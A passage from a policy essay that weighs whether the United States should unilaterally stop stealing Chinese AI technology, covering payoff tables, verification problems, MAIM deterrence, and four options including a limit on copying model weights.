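The paper illustrates this with a table of payoffs. Each side initially gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The paper then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a rushed race. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, partly because a rival could steal the leader's weights and catch up. A state that expects its rival to hold back then has no reason to race, since it gets 3 either way.

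The argument is less persuasive for theft. China's main fear is presumably that an American lab will build something overwhelming, and a promise not to steal Chinese technology would not slow that lab down. By reducing break-ins, the promise might still make Chinese officials less worried about sabotage, since hackers who can copy a model may also be able to damage it. This is again an inference, and it depends on Chinese officials noticing the drop in break-ins.

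Ending Chinese theft could make China more afraid. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If espionage works, rivals may keep pace with the project, and if it fails, they may turn to military force. Theft gives a follower a way to avoid being left behind, so a follower that gave it up would want some other assurance about what the leader was building.

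### The case against

The first objection is that nobody can check compliance. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that an AI programme that keeps an agreement looks the same as one that breaks it, and that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage limits in the Washington Naval Treaty. A side that cheats therefore gains an edge over one that accepts the limits.

This is a better argument against relying on a Chinese promise than against American restraint. In the first example, the leader loses only 0.5 by stopping even if the follower never does. But if Chinese officials cannot tell that American agencies have stopped, the restraint is unlikely to influence them.

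Open models help only a little in detecting theft. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and check whether it meets agreed standards, without trusting the country that made it. Such tests rarely show how the developer built the model, though Mahmood notes that one DeepSeek model often identified itself to users as ChatGPT because so much of its training data came from OpenAI. An intelligence agency that studied a stolen model in secret would leave no product for outsiders to test.

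The leader could also miss a breakthrough. If a Chinese lab built a powerful model in secret, American officials might learn of it only when someone used it. Chinese developers have reduced this risk by publishing their work, but it will grow if they start keeping their best models closed.

A third objection is that a state that gives up theft unilaterally cannot later offer to stop in exchange for a concession. In 1994 Senator Dennis DeConcini, whom ITIF quotes, asked why the United States should "hamstring itself" while other countries used their intelligence services to help their industries. The payoffs suggest that in the first example the follower would give up at most 0.5 to make the leader stop, far less than the 5 it gains from its own theft. If the lead narrowed as in the second table, the follower would give up as much as 4.

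On present figures, Washington would lose little leverage by giving up theft, and it has better bargaining chips. The Next Web described American action to protect AI technology as a bargaining chip before the May summit. Beijing probably cares more about whether Washington punishes Chinese companies than about whether the NSA copies models that China's labs often publish anyway.

### Deterrence and the need to watch rivals

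In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold war's mutual assured destruction. Spying on rivals' AI projects is essential to it. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals watch its projects closely. If they see one nearing success, they disable it, probably by hacking but if necessary by attacking data centres. Since each side expects the other to do this, neither tries to achieve dominance on its own.

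A state cannot deter a project it does not know about. If the United States stopped spying on Chinese labs, China might think it could finish a secret project before anyone intervened. This argument, from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, counts heavily against any promise to refrain from theft that would also stop American agencies from watching those labs, though they were not writing about such promises.

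AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that watching may not work well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and is much easier to hide. Progress could also come too quickly, or in too many labs at once, for intelligence agencies to follow.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act until it was too late. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's January 2025 model had surprised them, even though no public promise barred American agencies from spying on the company.

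This shows that spying can fail, not that it is useless. It also weakens the claim that a leading power would lose a clear view of its rivals by refraining from theft. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the theory partly by arguing that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, which would give states a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. That explains why they would want to stop a rival's project, but they would have to find the project before they could sabotage it.

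The most important objection for a policy on theft is that there is, in the words of the AI Frontiers reply, "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead. Suppose an agency reads a lab's internal test results to find out whether its new model can design weapons. The same files may explain how the lab trained the model. A limit on copying would have to specify what the agency may do with such material, because the agency could not always avoid collecting it.

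If deterrence requires each side to see the other's projects, China must be able to watch American labs too. Perfect American security would stop Chinese theft but would also hide the projects that China is supposed to deter. According to AI Frontiers, it is an open question whether either government would accept the other's spying in exchange for stability.

Talks could provide some warning without spying. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought discussing AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). They set the next round for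 November (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026, citing Reuters).

A notification system would be most useful when something had gone wrong and both sides wanted to prevent panic. A government that hoped to exploit a breakthrough would have no reason to report it, so talks are a poor substitute for monitoring the other side.

### Four possible policies

The leading power could go first in at least four ways, which differ in how much it would give up and how much of the change a rival could observe.

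| Policy | What the leader gives up | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Full abstention** | All secret collection against foreign AI developers | The published order, and perhaps fewer break-ins |
| **No theft for companies' benefit** | Secrets that would help its own companies compete | The published rule, but not who receives stolen material |
| **No copying of weights, though watching continues** | Its own copies of unreleased models | The published rule, and sometimes whether an intruder tried to copy weights |
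| **A public offer that lapses unless matched** | Whatever the offer covers, for a fixed time | The terms and the deadline, but usually not whether the leader complies |

Abstaining from theft entirely would be the simplest rule to state, and Schelling thought simplicity an advantage. But the leader would lose most of its secret warning of a rival's progress, and the rival would have little evidence of the restraint beyond the announcement.

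Something like full abstention may be possible between close allies. Baker writes that the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance depend on one another so heavily that spying on each other is impractical. The United States and China have no comparable relationship. None of the writers discussed here recommends that Washington stop watching Chinese labs altogether, and the deterrence argument is a good reason to keep watching them.

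The United States already has a policy against stealing for companies' benefit, so announcing it again would offer China nothing new, and China still could not verify that the United States was following it.

Baker thinks the ban on commercial theft should change. He would limit help to industries that China has targeted and to companies that have security clearances, strong cybersecurity and few foreign ties. He also argues that dropping the ban need not endanger the data-transfer agreement with the EU, because the EU never asked for the ban when negotiating it. ITIF prefers to keep the ban and proposes a trial in which agencies could warn vetted American companies about problems such as corruption or hidden subsidies behind a Chinese bid for a foreign contract, but could not give them trade secrets.

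One of Baker's own warnings is a good reason to keep the ban for AI. He suspects that Chinese army officers began selling stolen secrets to the highest bidder, and that Xi took commercial hacking away from them partly because of this corruption. He admits he may be wrong, but a leading lab's training methods could be worth enormous sums to its competitors, so American officials who handled them would face the same temptation.

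**A rule against copying model weights** would still let agencies read messages and track chips for warning of a dangerous project. The closest published idea comes from Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who suggested that Washington and Beijing define red lines on several AI dangers, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, consider this too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Triolo meant red lines that both governments would draw, so a limit adopted by one government alone would extend his idea.

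A rival could observe slightly more under this policy. The weights of a leading model are very large files, so a lab that monitors its outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing when someone copies them, even without any access to American agencies. If the lab caught American hackers several times and they had never tried to move the weights, it would have some evidence that the limit was real, but it might suspect that it had caught them before they got to the weights.

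The agency would mainly lose the ability to copy an unreleased military model and test it at home. An exception for military models would restore most of that ability, but it would also make the limit harder to recognise, since many Chinese labs have military customers. The limit would also have loopholes, since an agency could steal training methods or use a hacked account to query a model without copying it.

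Even so, this seems the best of the four as a first step. The United States would give up little while most good Chinese models are open, and it would avoid creating extra copies of dangerous models while keeping most of the intelligence that deterrence requires. This judgement is an inference from the arguments above and would need revisiting if China closed its best models or the United States lost its lead.

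The United States could also make a public offer that expires. The president might announce that American agencies will not copy any foreign lab's weights for one year, invite China to make the same commitment, and promise to renew the limit only if China does. Osgood, by contrast, wanted the first state to keep making small concessions for some time even without a response.

A deadline alone would put little pressure on China, because resumed American theft would leave the follower only 0.5 worse off in the first example. A deadline would matter more alongside sanctions. With the penalties in the second table, the follower would keep stealing from a leader that had stopped for good, but would accept a limit that ended if it cheated.

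The offer would also have to define what counts as China matching American restraint. China could make the promise and keep stealing, so the United States would need to decide in advance what evidence would end the arrangement. It would also need to decide whether distillation counts as theft. China defends distillation as a common technique and would probably refuse an offer that prohibited it, but an offer that left it out would not stop the copying American labs complain about most.

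MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep such bargains out of the AI dialogue. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard for its own reasons. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to say this, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

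They do not propose a parallel statement on stealing model weights, but one would avoid an ultimatum and let both governments present the limit as their own idea. It would work only if China already saw an advantage in refraining. The nuclear statement required neither side to give up anything it wanted, whereas China may still want American weights. China would have more reason to agree once its labs feared losing closed models of their own.
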